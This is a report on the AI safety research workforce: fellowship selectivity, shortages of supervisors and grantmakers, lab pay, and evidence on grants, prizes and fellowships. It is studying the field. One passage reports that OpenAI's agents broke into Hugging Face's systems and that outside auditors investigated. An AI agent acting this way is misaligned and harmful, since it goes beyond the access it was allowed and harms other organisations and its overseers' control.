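Practical constraints explain more of the uneven spread across topics than researchers copying whoever came first. Most of the crowded topics can be studied with a downloadable model and a standard test, in time for a conference deadline. Topics that require a company's records, human participants or secrecy have few papers. Agent foundations requires none of these, but its results are hard to test and reviewers may struggle to judge them. If researchers had just copied whoever came first, some of the crowded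 topics would probably be awkward to study or publish.

Most of these choices are reasonable individually, but too many of them depend on the same things. Interpretability could help with many safety problems, and when well-informed people disagree about whether a line of work deserves top or bottom marks, some researchers should pursue it and many should do something else. But if automated tests of current chatbots poorly predict how later systems behave in use, much of the work on red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training could lose value at the same time. Another researcher would probably add more by auditing a deployed system or studying its users than by joining the hundreds of teams already testing chatbots, provided that a company or government gives them access.

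## Whether the shortage is of willing researchers or of jobs and supervisors

Researchers' choices limit the size of the AI safety field only if everyone suitable who chooses it can find a place. Another qualified applicant enlarges the field when jobs are unfilled, but not when employers are already turning qualified people away. Both situations existed in 2026, when thousands of people were turned down for training places while organisations with the money to expand couldn't find staff.

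### Who gets turned away

MATS is the best-known fellowship in technical AI safety. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, twice the 2025 headcount for the entire field. Only 126 of the applicants (5.7%) received offers.

| Stage | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
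| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Received an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

The first screen removed only people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. The largest cut came next, when MATS used a language model to score the remaining applications and dropped 1,187 of them. MATS made this cut to reduce the pool to a size mentors could review, so a low score doesn't mean the applicant couldn't do research.

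The clearest cases of qualified people without a place are the 63 applicants whom mentors ranked but MATS put on its waiting list, half as many as received offers. The total number of such people is probably higher, since nearly two thirds of applications never reached a mentor, but it could still be far below 2,000.

Other programmes are about as selective. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats estimates from a LessWrong post that selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a little over 30 people. Adding up the applications to all these programmes would overstate the number of people applying, because many apply to several. If the chances were independent, someone with a 5% chance at each of ten programmes would have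 about a 40% chance of getting into at least one. In practice the chances are correlated because the programmes select for similar things, so applicants tend to get several offers or none.

Garg, who compiled the fellowship listings, had spent months applying for short-term research posts in AI safety, mostly without success. Others complain of being referred, in rejection letters, to introductory courses they have already finished. People can still study AI safety at a university, so rejection doesn't always end a career in the field.

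Some people who have tried to enter the field argue that it trains too many researchers and too few managers, founders, communicators and policy specialists. Nearly all the fellowships are for researchers, so a talented manager who is a mediocre researcher may have to compete for one to get noticed. People who hire for the field reply that they can teach a technical person to manage, but can't easily teach a manager enough to judge technical work.

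The MATS figures slightly support this complaint. Of the applicants who chose policy and strategy, 3.8% received offers, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research. But applicants could choose several tracks, and the policy track trains researchers too. For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

### Employers who can't fill their jobs

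Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In August 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that the main limit on safety research was talent rather than money. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an account of the interview on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said that METR could raise the money for it but that there weren't enough suitable people. The UK's AI Security Institute has also called hiring its bottleneck.

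Demand for people who can audit AI companies may soon rise. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes growing support for laws that would require outside audits of these companies. Illinois passed a fairly light version in July 2026. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, says very few people can answer the technical questions involved. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

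An employer's claim that it can't find enough good applicants is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every employer would like better ones. It would help to know how many applicants METR rejects, how close they come to being hired, and how many people decline its offers. Still, METR has money, pays well and wants to grow many times over, so it would probably have more than 35 staff if suitable people were easy to find.

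A shortage of experienced researchers would explain both kinds of evidence. METR needs people who can design a test that nobody has built before and recognise when a surprising result is a mistake. Most fellowship applicants haven't led a project of this kind, although they aren't all novices. By informal accounts, the typical person admitted to a selective fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a major machine learning conference. MATS describes the reduction of AI risk as "talent-constrained" yet turns away 94% of applicants, which is consistent if the scarce talent is the kind that takes years to develop.

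Employers could train more newcomers themselves, but they don't receive the full benefit. Suppose that training a newcomer takes up $150,000 worth of senior researchers' time, and that the newcomer's work is then worth $100,000 a year more than their salary. The training pays for itself in 18 months. If the newcomer leaves for a frontier lab after a year, the organisation has lost $50,000, even though the field may have gained a good researcher. An organisation that expects this will advertise for experienced people instead, and so will its competitors. Employers may therefore report a talent shortage partly because none of them has enough reason to train people.

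### How supervision limits growth

A field short of supervisors can't train everyone who applies, and the people it does train take years to become supervisors themselves. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors who each take on two newcomers a year, and one newcomer in four becomes a supervisor four years after starting. For the first four years, the field trains 200 people a year whether 400 or 4,000 apply. More applicants let supervisors be choosier, which may raise quality.

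| | Supervisors at the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers a year, four years to become a supervisor | 100 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 375 |
| Four newcomers a year, four years to become a supervisor | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Two newcomers a year, two years to become a supervisor | 100 | 150 | 275 | 513 | 956 |

Doubling the number of newcomers does not increase the number of supervisors in the first three years, whereas halving the time newcomers need to become supervisors increases it after two. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. The example also makes two optimistic assumptions, that supervisors with four newcomers train them as well as those with two, and that no supervisor leaves. If 10% left each year, the field in the first row would shrink to 73 supervisors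 after three years, before its first trainees were ready to replace them.

The quickest way to get more supervisors is to persuade people who already supervise other research to switch to safety. In the example, 50 machine learning professors who switched would immediately add as many supervisors as the field's own training produces in four years. They would need time to learn which safety problems matter, but they already know how to run a group and would bring their own posts and students. They would therefore create places in the field, while one more student trying to enter may make no difference if a hundred others want the same place.

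However, a shortage of willing mentors may not be the only constraint on MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, which ended up with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. By summer 2026, a typical cohort had about 100 mentors but only about 120 fellows, so the number of mentors had grown much faster than the number of places. Some prospective mentors may not have been good enough, and some may have wanted only one fellow or none of those on offer. Money, housing and office space could also have limited numbers. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three, which adds places without requiring a larger building.

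MATS has also begun to fill the gap between a first project and independent research. Its Residency pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own long-term safety agendas for six to 24 months. The Residency takes up to 30 people a year, far fewer than the fellowship. But if even half of them became supervisors because of the program, it could do more for the field's growth than a much larger number of places for beginners.

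### The pull of frontier labs

Frontier labs want the same experienced people and have been bidding up their pay for more than a decade. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, staffing cost DeepMind about $345,000 per employee in 2014, the year Google bought it. The highest pay in AI had reached $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. A hiring spree by Meta then raised pay for top people further.

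A few nonprofits now try to match lab pay. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs. In September 2026 it offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks, according to *METR DFIR Role*, a critical post by the security blogger Ottenheimer (2026). But a nonprofit can't offer shares, which can be worth far more than the salary at a company whose value is rising quickly. Universities and governments rarely come close to matching either the salaries or the shares. A MATS fellow in autumn 2026 received $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, so moving from a fellowship to a lab can multiply someone's income several times.

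AI labs attract researchers with more than money. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Such work gives a researcher direct influence over how a widely used system behaves. Labs can also offer access to unreleased models and far more compute than an outside group could afford.

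Safety researchers disagree about whether moving to an AI lab does good. Those in favour argue that a safety method helps only if developers use it, and that people inside a lab can see problems early and argue for delay. Critics reply that safety staff can make a lab's products more attractive and so help it race, and that employees are less free to publish bad news. Some of the safety staff's work might also have happened without them, because the lab needed it for commercial reasons.

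Whether a researcher's move from a nonprofit to a lab increases useful safety work depends largely on how easily each employer can replace the person. Suppose a researcher does 100 units of useful safety work a year at a nonprofit and could do 150 at a lab, where the next choice would do 120. If the researcher moves, the lab gains 30 units, while the nonprofit loses 100 until it fills the vacancy. If access to unreleased models let the researcher do 300 units at the lab, and nobody else there could do more than 120, the lab would gain at least 180 and the move would be clearly worthwhile. Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that vacancies at some nonprofits last a long time, which strengthens the case for staying. The same reasoning applies when one nonprofit recruits from another. Someone involved in METR's hiring once estimated that only two or three of its staff had left full-time technical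 safety jobs to join, but others in the field doubted that its growth had harmed other groups so little.

Labs sometimes give outside researchers access too, but they set the conditions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ottenheimer, drawing on METR's report, notes that METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled, and that OpenAI could redact the results. An employee would probably have seen more, but readers would have had less reason to trust an employee's published findings.

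The three labs in the 2025 headcount employed only about one in seven of the technical safety researchers it counted. Their share of experienced researchers could be much higher, since they have more reason to compete for someone who can lead a team than for a beginner.

### Money from AI companies

Funders also have a shortage of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Each would then be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. Besides reading proposals, their job includes finding founders and designing new projects.

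Hiring grantmakers has been difficult. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of them had held back the funder's spending. When the funder looked for what it was missing, it was also surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. In 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious safety projects. Founders, like supervisors, usually have several years' experience, so more money doesn't create more jobs straight away.

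There may soon be much more money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at that price. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has matched its staff's donations. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects these commitments to cover about a fifth of its shares, or some $300 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

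Little of this money has to go to safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep its own safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers whose jobs AI affects. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a charitable foundation, it has no required minimum payout each year. Founders and employees may be a better source of money for outside researchers. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and counts AI safety among them.

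*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI are both listed. That projection covers giving to all causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, several times what Hazell estimated for early 2026. If 0.5% did, the field would get $200 million a year.

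Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Anthropic's $75 billion pledge would shrink to $15 billion. Chen suspects that two established safety funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. One person Chen consulted passed on Claude's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably come with slower progress in AI. But the damage could outlast the crash, because a group that had to lay off its senior researchers could need years to replace them.

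The same dependence on AI wealth also affects researchers' independence. Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their market value. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI. Researchers whose future funding comes from AI wealth have a reason to avoid conclusions that would reduce that wealth, though neither case shows that anyone softened a finding.

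A boom also makes researchers more expensive. Donations grow when AI companies are worth more, but so do the salaries and shares those companies offer. If donations tripled while the cost of employing a good researcher doubled, funders could employ only 50% more people. If the number of people able to lead projects hardly grew, much of the new money would go to paying the same people more.

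## What grants, prizes and fellowships do to researchers' choices

The scarcest people in AI safety are those who can already lead research, and the quickest way to get more of them is to recruit from other fields. Funders can try to recruit them with grants, prizes and fellowships. How much funders need to offer depends on what a researcher loses by moving.

### What it costs to change topic

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) estimated this loss from 25.8 million papers. They compared the journals a researcher cited in each paper with those they had cited before. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if every journal is new. Someone who had always cited journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, would score 0.5.

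Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% for papers furthest from it. The gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Lack of expertise is the obvious explanation for the pivot penalty, but the timing of rewards is a possible alternative. If papers on a new topic take longer to earn citations, an early count makes them look worse than they are. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), published by the research review service The Unjournal, raises this possibility. It praises the paper's data but questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and finds the benefits of moving under-explored.

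Taken at face value, the figures mean that the largest moves cut a researcher's chance of a highly cited paper by about 70%. Society could still gain if a highly cited paper on the new topic were worth more than 3.4 times as much as one on the old topic. But the researcher would lose citations, and most of the gain would go to other people.

Many moves into AI safety are much shorter. A machine learning researcher who starts studying how language models work internally can keep using the same tools and citing the same conferences, so Hill, Yin and colleagues' measure might hardly register the change. A mathematician or psychologist would have to move further. The short distance for machine learning researchers may partly explain why so many machine learning teams began publishing safety papers without help from any safety organisation.

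Changing topics can even benefit researchers when their field has just changed. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied scientists during the rise of deep learning and compared the text of their new papers with their earlier ones. After 2013, those who moved further from their old work had more citation impact, though they published less. AI is again changing quickly, so people who move into safety now might do better than the average researcher who changes topics across all of science. Publishing less would still worry someone who needs several papers before a contract ends.

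Changing disciplines is also difficult early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A safety fellowship can provide such a reference, but the lower graduation rate suggests that changing disciplines remains difficult after admission.

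### The rush into Covid-19 research

Researchers will change topics in very large numbers if the reason is strong enough. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) counted about 720,000 people who had helped to write some 210,000 publications on Covid-19 by August 2021. No grant programme could have paid that many people to switch. The disease affected almost everyone, funders and journals gave it priority, and many scientists couldn't do their usual work because their laboratories had closed.

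The work varied greatly in quality. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 Covid papers with earlier clinical papers. Journals accepted the typical Covid paper in 13 days, against 110 for the earlier ones, and the Covid papers scored lower on method for every type of study. Some of that drop must come from haste and hospital conditions, and would have happened even if only specialists had written the papers. But Hill, Yin and colleagues also found a pivot penalty in Covid research, so urgency didn't remove the disadvantage of being new to a subject.

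The best results came from large, organised efforts. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial tested treatments on thousands of hospital patients under one plan and showed within about 100 days that a cheap steroid saved lives. In the United States, Operation Warp Speed brought federal agencies and companies together to develop vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* credits the programme with beating the previous record for developing a vaccine by about three years. It advises anyone copying the programme to look first at the state of the underlying science.

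Covid-19 vaccine developers knew what a successful vaccine had to do and how to test it, and they could draw on years of earlier work. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a method will keep a highly capable AI system safe. A sudden rush of researchers into AI safety after a serious AI accident could therefore produce many papers, as the Covid rush did, but no solution comparable to the vaccines.

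### Paying scientists to switch

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often sets money aside for health topics it wants scientists to study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. Each call lists its objectives and the money available, and comparing the objectives with a scientist's earlier papers shows how far the scientist would have to move. If scientists apply for distant topics only when much more money is available, the extra money is a measure of the price of moving. Myers's model also accounts for scientists considering how many others will apply.

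Even a small change in a scientist's research direction is expensive. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no dollar amount but still describes the necessary funding as substantial. To illustrate the size of the change, Dinerstein's summary of the draft, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach.

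The NIH didn't set these amounts at random. If it offered more for topics that scientists disliked, money would seem to affect their choices less than it does, and the true price of getting them to switch would be lower than estimated. A biomedical laboratory also has to replace equipment and staff when it changes direction, whereas a machine learning group may need only different code.

Targeted calls mostly attract people who already do similar work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to a call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Larger awards also drew more applicants, but they had much less effect than similarity. A funder who wants more safety research therefore risks spending most of the money on people who would have done it anyway.

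Researchers attracted by funding may also leave when it ends. Dinerstein reports that the NIH grants raised the number of papers by 16–24% but not their quality, as measured by the standing of the journals, and that many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant ended. The published abstract is more favourable and suggests that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than repaid, because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

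Applying for a targeted grant may affect what researchers work on more than winning it does. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared scientists who applied to targeted Swedish grant calls with a matched group of similar scientists who had not. The applicants' later papers moved closer to the topic of the call than the non-applicants' papers did, but winning and losing applicants moved at a similar rate.

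One explanation is that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if the funder turns them down. If so, a call changes the work of many more people than it funds, and a funder should make it easy for newcomers to apply. The other explanation is that the applicants were already moving toward the topic, so the call changed very little. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have distinguished between the two.

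Taking money away has a clearer effect. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) describes a study by Furman and colleagues of President George W. Bush's 2001 limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. American output fell 30–40% behind that of scientists abroad, then later recovered, largely through international collaborations. The comparison is strong evidence that money matters, because the change was sudden and applied to only one country. But the study covers researchers who had already chosen the topic, and keeping them may be much cheaper than recruiting others.

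### Calls for safety research

Several funders now use targeted calls to attract newcomers to AI safety. The largest government example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the UK government announced the project's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund totalled about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 per project, and the institute offered up to £1 million.

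In its call for proposals, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* welcomed people who "may have never considered this topic before". If getting such people to switch topics cost as much as Myers's draft suggests, grants of this size would do little to change an established laboratory's direction. They could be enough to move a theorist who needs a postdoc and a computer, or a machine learning group already close to the subject.

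In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months. It asked applicants to begin with a statement of no more than 300 words. A statement this short makes it easy for outsiders to apply, but rejected applicants will have done less of the reading and planning that might have drawn them into the field.

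Neither funder has published a comparison of winners with rejected applicants. The number of projects funded doesn't show how much research the money added. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, has tried to deal with this by asking for research that would not happen without the grant, but every applicant has a reason to say that about their own project.

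Larger budgets can also raise researchers' pay. Myers's 2016 review cites a study by Austan Goolsbee, who found that each 10% increase in US government research spending came with a 4–5% rise in the wages of scientists in the areas it targeted. If the whole budget went to salaries, a 10% increase would buy only about 5% more research. Bound and colleagues did not find this pattern in newer and more detailed data on academic scientists, so wage rises may absorb less of the money.

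A sudden increase in funding may also draw in researchers whom later budgets cannot support. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, this may have happened to young scientists when Congress doubled the NIH's budget over the six years from 1998. They recommend bridging grants for people caught by a fall in funding. A safety funder with a fortune in AI shares could prepare for a crash in those shares by setting aside part of each year's money for such grants.

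### Prizes

Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser define scientific grants as upfront payments for research in promising but uncertain areas. A prize pays only after the work succeeds, so it does little for someone who needs a salary to start. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a review of the evidence, concludes that grants are probably the best way to support early-stage research. But thousands of researchers who didn't win a prize can learn from it that a topic is worth their attention.

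Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, looked for such an effect in more than 11,000 topics from 19 disciplines. They matched prizewinning topics to similar topics without a prize and followed both for five to ten years. The prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than their matches, gained 37% more new researchers and kept 55% more of their existing ones. Differences in funding did not account for this growth. It was larger when the prize came with money, belonged to a single discipline or rewarded recent work.

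Prize committees look for promising topics, which makes it hard to tell whether the prizes caused this growth. Matching can account for a topic's past growth, but not for how much well-informed judges expect it to grow. If a committee gives a prize to a method just as laboratories are starting to use it, the topic will grow with or without the prize. Comparing winning topics with those that narrowly missed the same prize would be a better test, because the judges had high hopes for both.

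Some of the growth must also come from work that would otherwise have gone to other topics. A prize for work on AI deception could draw people away from other safety problems that need them more.

Computer science has room for a new prize. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, in *The "Missing Nobels"*, screened about 2,700 international prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. Half of the 99 began after 1980 and a third after 2000, so a new prize can become prestigious. Few of them are in computer science, given the field's size. A safety prize would need clear rules about which work qualifies, because Bryan and Lemus's models show that prizes can lead researchers to choose the easiest qualifying problem.

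### Choosing grants by lottery

A funder's effect on research also depends on how it chooses whom to fund. Shahar Avin (2019), in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, took a landscape model like Weisberg and Muldoon's and added a funding body, so that scientists could explore only with its support. On large landscapes, methods that chose at least some scientists at random did significantly better than peer review, which kept sending people to areas that reviewers already knew. Random choice had a smaller advantage on small landscapes.

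A lottery can help when a panel favors one topic. Suppose a funder has ten grants for two equally important topics, and n projects on a topic are worth 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Of 100 equally good proposals, 80 are on a familiar topic and 20 on a neglected one. A panel that slightly prefers the familiar topic gives it all ten grants, which are worth 0.97 in total. A lottery would on average fund eight familiar projects and two neglected ones, a split worth 1.45. A funder who deliberately gave five grants to each topic would do better still, with 1.66.

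The lottery fixes the panel's bias but doesn't change what applicants choose to work on. If 80% of safety researchers crowd into one topic, about 80% of the grants will go to that topic. A funder that chooses centrally can correct the crowding if it knows which topics need more people. Avin's simulations therefore support lotteries more strongly where funders know little, as they may in theoretical alignment research, than where they can see an obvious gap.

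Real reviewers are biased, but they judge proposals better than the simulated panels do. Myers's 2016 review describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers gave lower marks to more novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. But other studies in the review found that NIH panels can identify the better research ideas, and that reviewers' superior knowledge of their own fields usually outweighs any bias towards those fields. Choosing proposals entirely at random would make no use of that knowledge.

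Supporters of lotteries also point to the time researchers waste on applications. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) argues that competing for a grant need not cause too much effort if the effort itself serves the public good. A safety researcher who spends two weeks planning an experiment for a proposal has done something useful, even if the money goes to someone else. The same would not be true of two weeks spent on formatting and budget tables.

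Some funders have combined peer review with random selection. Avin's *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2019) describes such schemes at the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. Reviewers can first remove the weak proposals, and the funder can then choose among the rest at random.

### What happens to fellows

Fellowships are the most common way of bringing newcomers into AI safety. MATS has trained 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and finds the same share still working in the field, mostly at nonprofits.

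Both numbers are probably too high. The LinkedIn dataset covers only a third to half of all alumni, including 218 people from MATS, fewer than half of that programme's alumni. People who leave AI safety have less reason to mention a safety fellowship on their profile. The dataset's compiler sorted people quickly, partly with AI tools, and calls the 80% a rough indication. About 11% of the people in the dataset went on to another fellowship, so some of those who "still work in AI safety" may be moving from one temporary position to the next.

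An older survey shows how much nonresponse could matter. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) is based on 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

Short-term outcomes are less impressive. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 fellows who stayed on for a second phase. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. A third were doing independent research, which can mean living on a small grant while looking for a job.

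Even a perfectly accurate 80% figure would not measure the fellowship's effect, because MATS chooses people who are keen on AI safety and good at research, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 80 of every 100 fellows end up in the field. If 70 of 100 equally good applicants without a place would have done so too, the fellowship adds ten researchers, but if only 30 would have, it adds 50.

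Each additional researcher costs five times as much in the first case as in the second. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute. At $27,000 per fellow, the costs are $270,000 and $54,000. The true costs are higher, because these sums leave out housing, meals, staff and mentors' time, which could have gone to their own research.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made a publication much better. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 32 named greater research skill as a benefit, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS treats these answers as opinions from a group in which engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented.

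A stronger CV can help a fellow get a safety job that another applicant would have taken, which leaves the number of safety researchers unchanged. The field gains more when fellows become more skilled, particularly where employers have left posts empty for lack of good applicants. It also gains more when fellows start new organisations. About one in ten MATS alumni has co-founded an AI safety start-up, and these start-ups can employ people who never attended the programme.

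The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried to compare such effects in *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs* (2023) by estimating how many quality-adjusted research years its own and other groups' programmes would each add for a given amount of money. Each estimate depends on how many people the programme reaches, how much more safety research they do because of it, how able they are, how relevant their work is and how much less a year of research is worth if it comes later.

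The results varied enormously. A cheap social event for researchers at NeurIPS was estimated to be far more cost-effective than a residential programme for gifted teenagers, because it reached people who could begin safety research straight away. But the amount of extra research an event causes is an assumption in the model. If the social event changes a professor's plans a tenth as much as assumed, it is a tenth as cost-effective. Funders can use such estimates to see which assumptions matter, but not as a substitute for measuring them.

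### How strong the evidence is

The table puts the interventions in order of how well the evidence shows an effect on researchers' choices, with the strongest first.

| Intervention | Best evidence | Main weakness | What it could change in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted grants | Who applied to real calls, and what they studied afterwards | Applicants may already have been changing direction | Numbers and mix |
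| Prizes | Growth of prizewinning topics compared with similar topics | Judges may pick topics that are about to grow | Mainly mix |
| Fellowships | Surveys and profiles of alumni | No comparison with similar people who had no place | Numbers, mix and skills |
| Funding lotteries | Computer simulations | Little evidence from real schemes | Mix |

Little is known about the interventions low in the table, but they may still work better than those with good evidence. Fellowships, for example, address the shortage of supervised places more directly than a prize could. Strong evidence also doesn't imply a large effect, as the targeted grants show.

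None of the four seems to improve research quality much by itself, judging by the NIH grants and the answers from MATS alumni. A funder who wants more reliable safety results would have to pay for them specifically, for instance by funding teams to repeat important tests.

### A trial that could settle more

Funders have rarely tested their own methods. The NIH has yet to embrace experiments on its own funding, as Myers (2023) points out in *Experimentation at NIH*. The Research on Research Institute finds little evidence on whether targeted funding does better than letting researchers propose their own topics. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants agencies to set up small units that would have access to applications and review scores and would run randomised trials.

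In AI safety, the largest gap in the evidence is what fellows would have done without a fellowship. MATS has data that could help fill it. For its summer 2026 cohort, it scored applicants to the empirical track with a formula that gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. About 600 of the highest scorers advanced to the next stage. Applicants just above the cutoff are almost the same as those just below it, so a difference in their later careers would suggest that advancing mattered.

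Most people just above that line don't get a place either. If one in 20 of them does, and a fellowship raises a person's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, the share who go into safety would be only 1.5 points higher just above the line than just below it. Detecting such a small difference would take about 15,000 people on each side.

A lottery at the final stage would work much better. MATS could have made 63 of its 126 summer offers to the applicants mentors most wanted, then drawn the other 63 at random from the 126 remaining applicants that mentors had ranked. The number of fellows would have been the same, and mentors would have lost little, since they had already judged everyone in the draw good enough to rank. MATS could hold a separate draw for each research area so that fellows still have suitable mentors.

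Researchers could then compare the winners and losers of the draw after two years. If 80% of the winners and 60% of the losers worked in AI safety, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two cohorts would be enough. If 70% of the losers worked in AI safety, the trial would need about 290 people in each group, or five cohorts. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could provide five in less than two years.

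Many applicants who lost the draw would join other fellowships, so the trial would compare a place at MATS with the next best option. That is the comparison a funder needs when deciding whether to pay for more places. The trial should also measure quality, by asking experts to rate each person's best work without telling them who won the draw.

Comparing individuals would not reveal whether a fellow had taken a job from someone else. To find out, researchers could ask employers whom they would have hired instead, if anyone. A funder could also randomly give extra places to some research areas and not others, and see whether the total number of people working in those areas grew.

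A similar trial could distinguish between the two explanations of the Swedish results. Before its next funding call, the UK's AI Security Institute could list 2,000 researchers in fields close to alignment and personally invite a random half to apply. If the invited half later published more alignment research than the other half, the call must have changed what some of them chose to study, whether or not they won a grant.

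## How labs divide compute and AI labour between safety and capability

Grants and fellowships change what people choose to study, but AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) work on whatever a manager gives them compute for. These agents do a growing share of the research at frontier labs, so when a lab divides its compute between safety and capability, it also divides its research labour.

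### Labour that a manager can assign

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount would work in nine months. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and many of the agents probably repeated each other's work. Still, OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on an alignment problem next week if it were willing to give up the chips' other uses.

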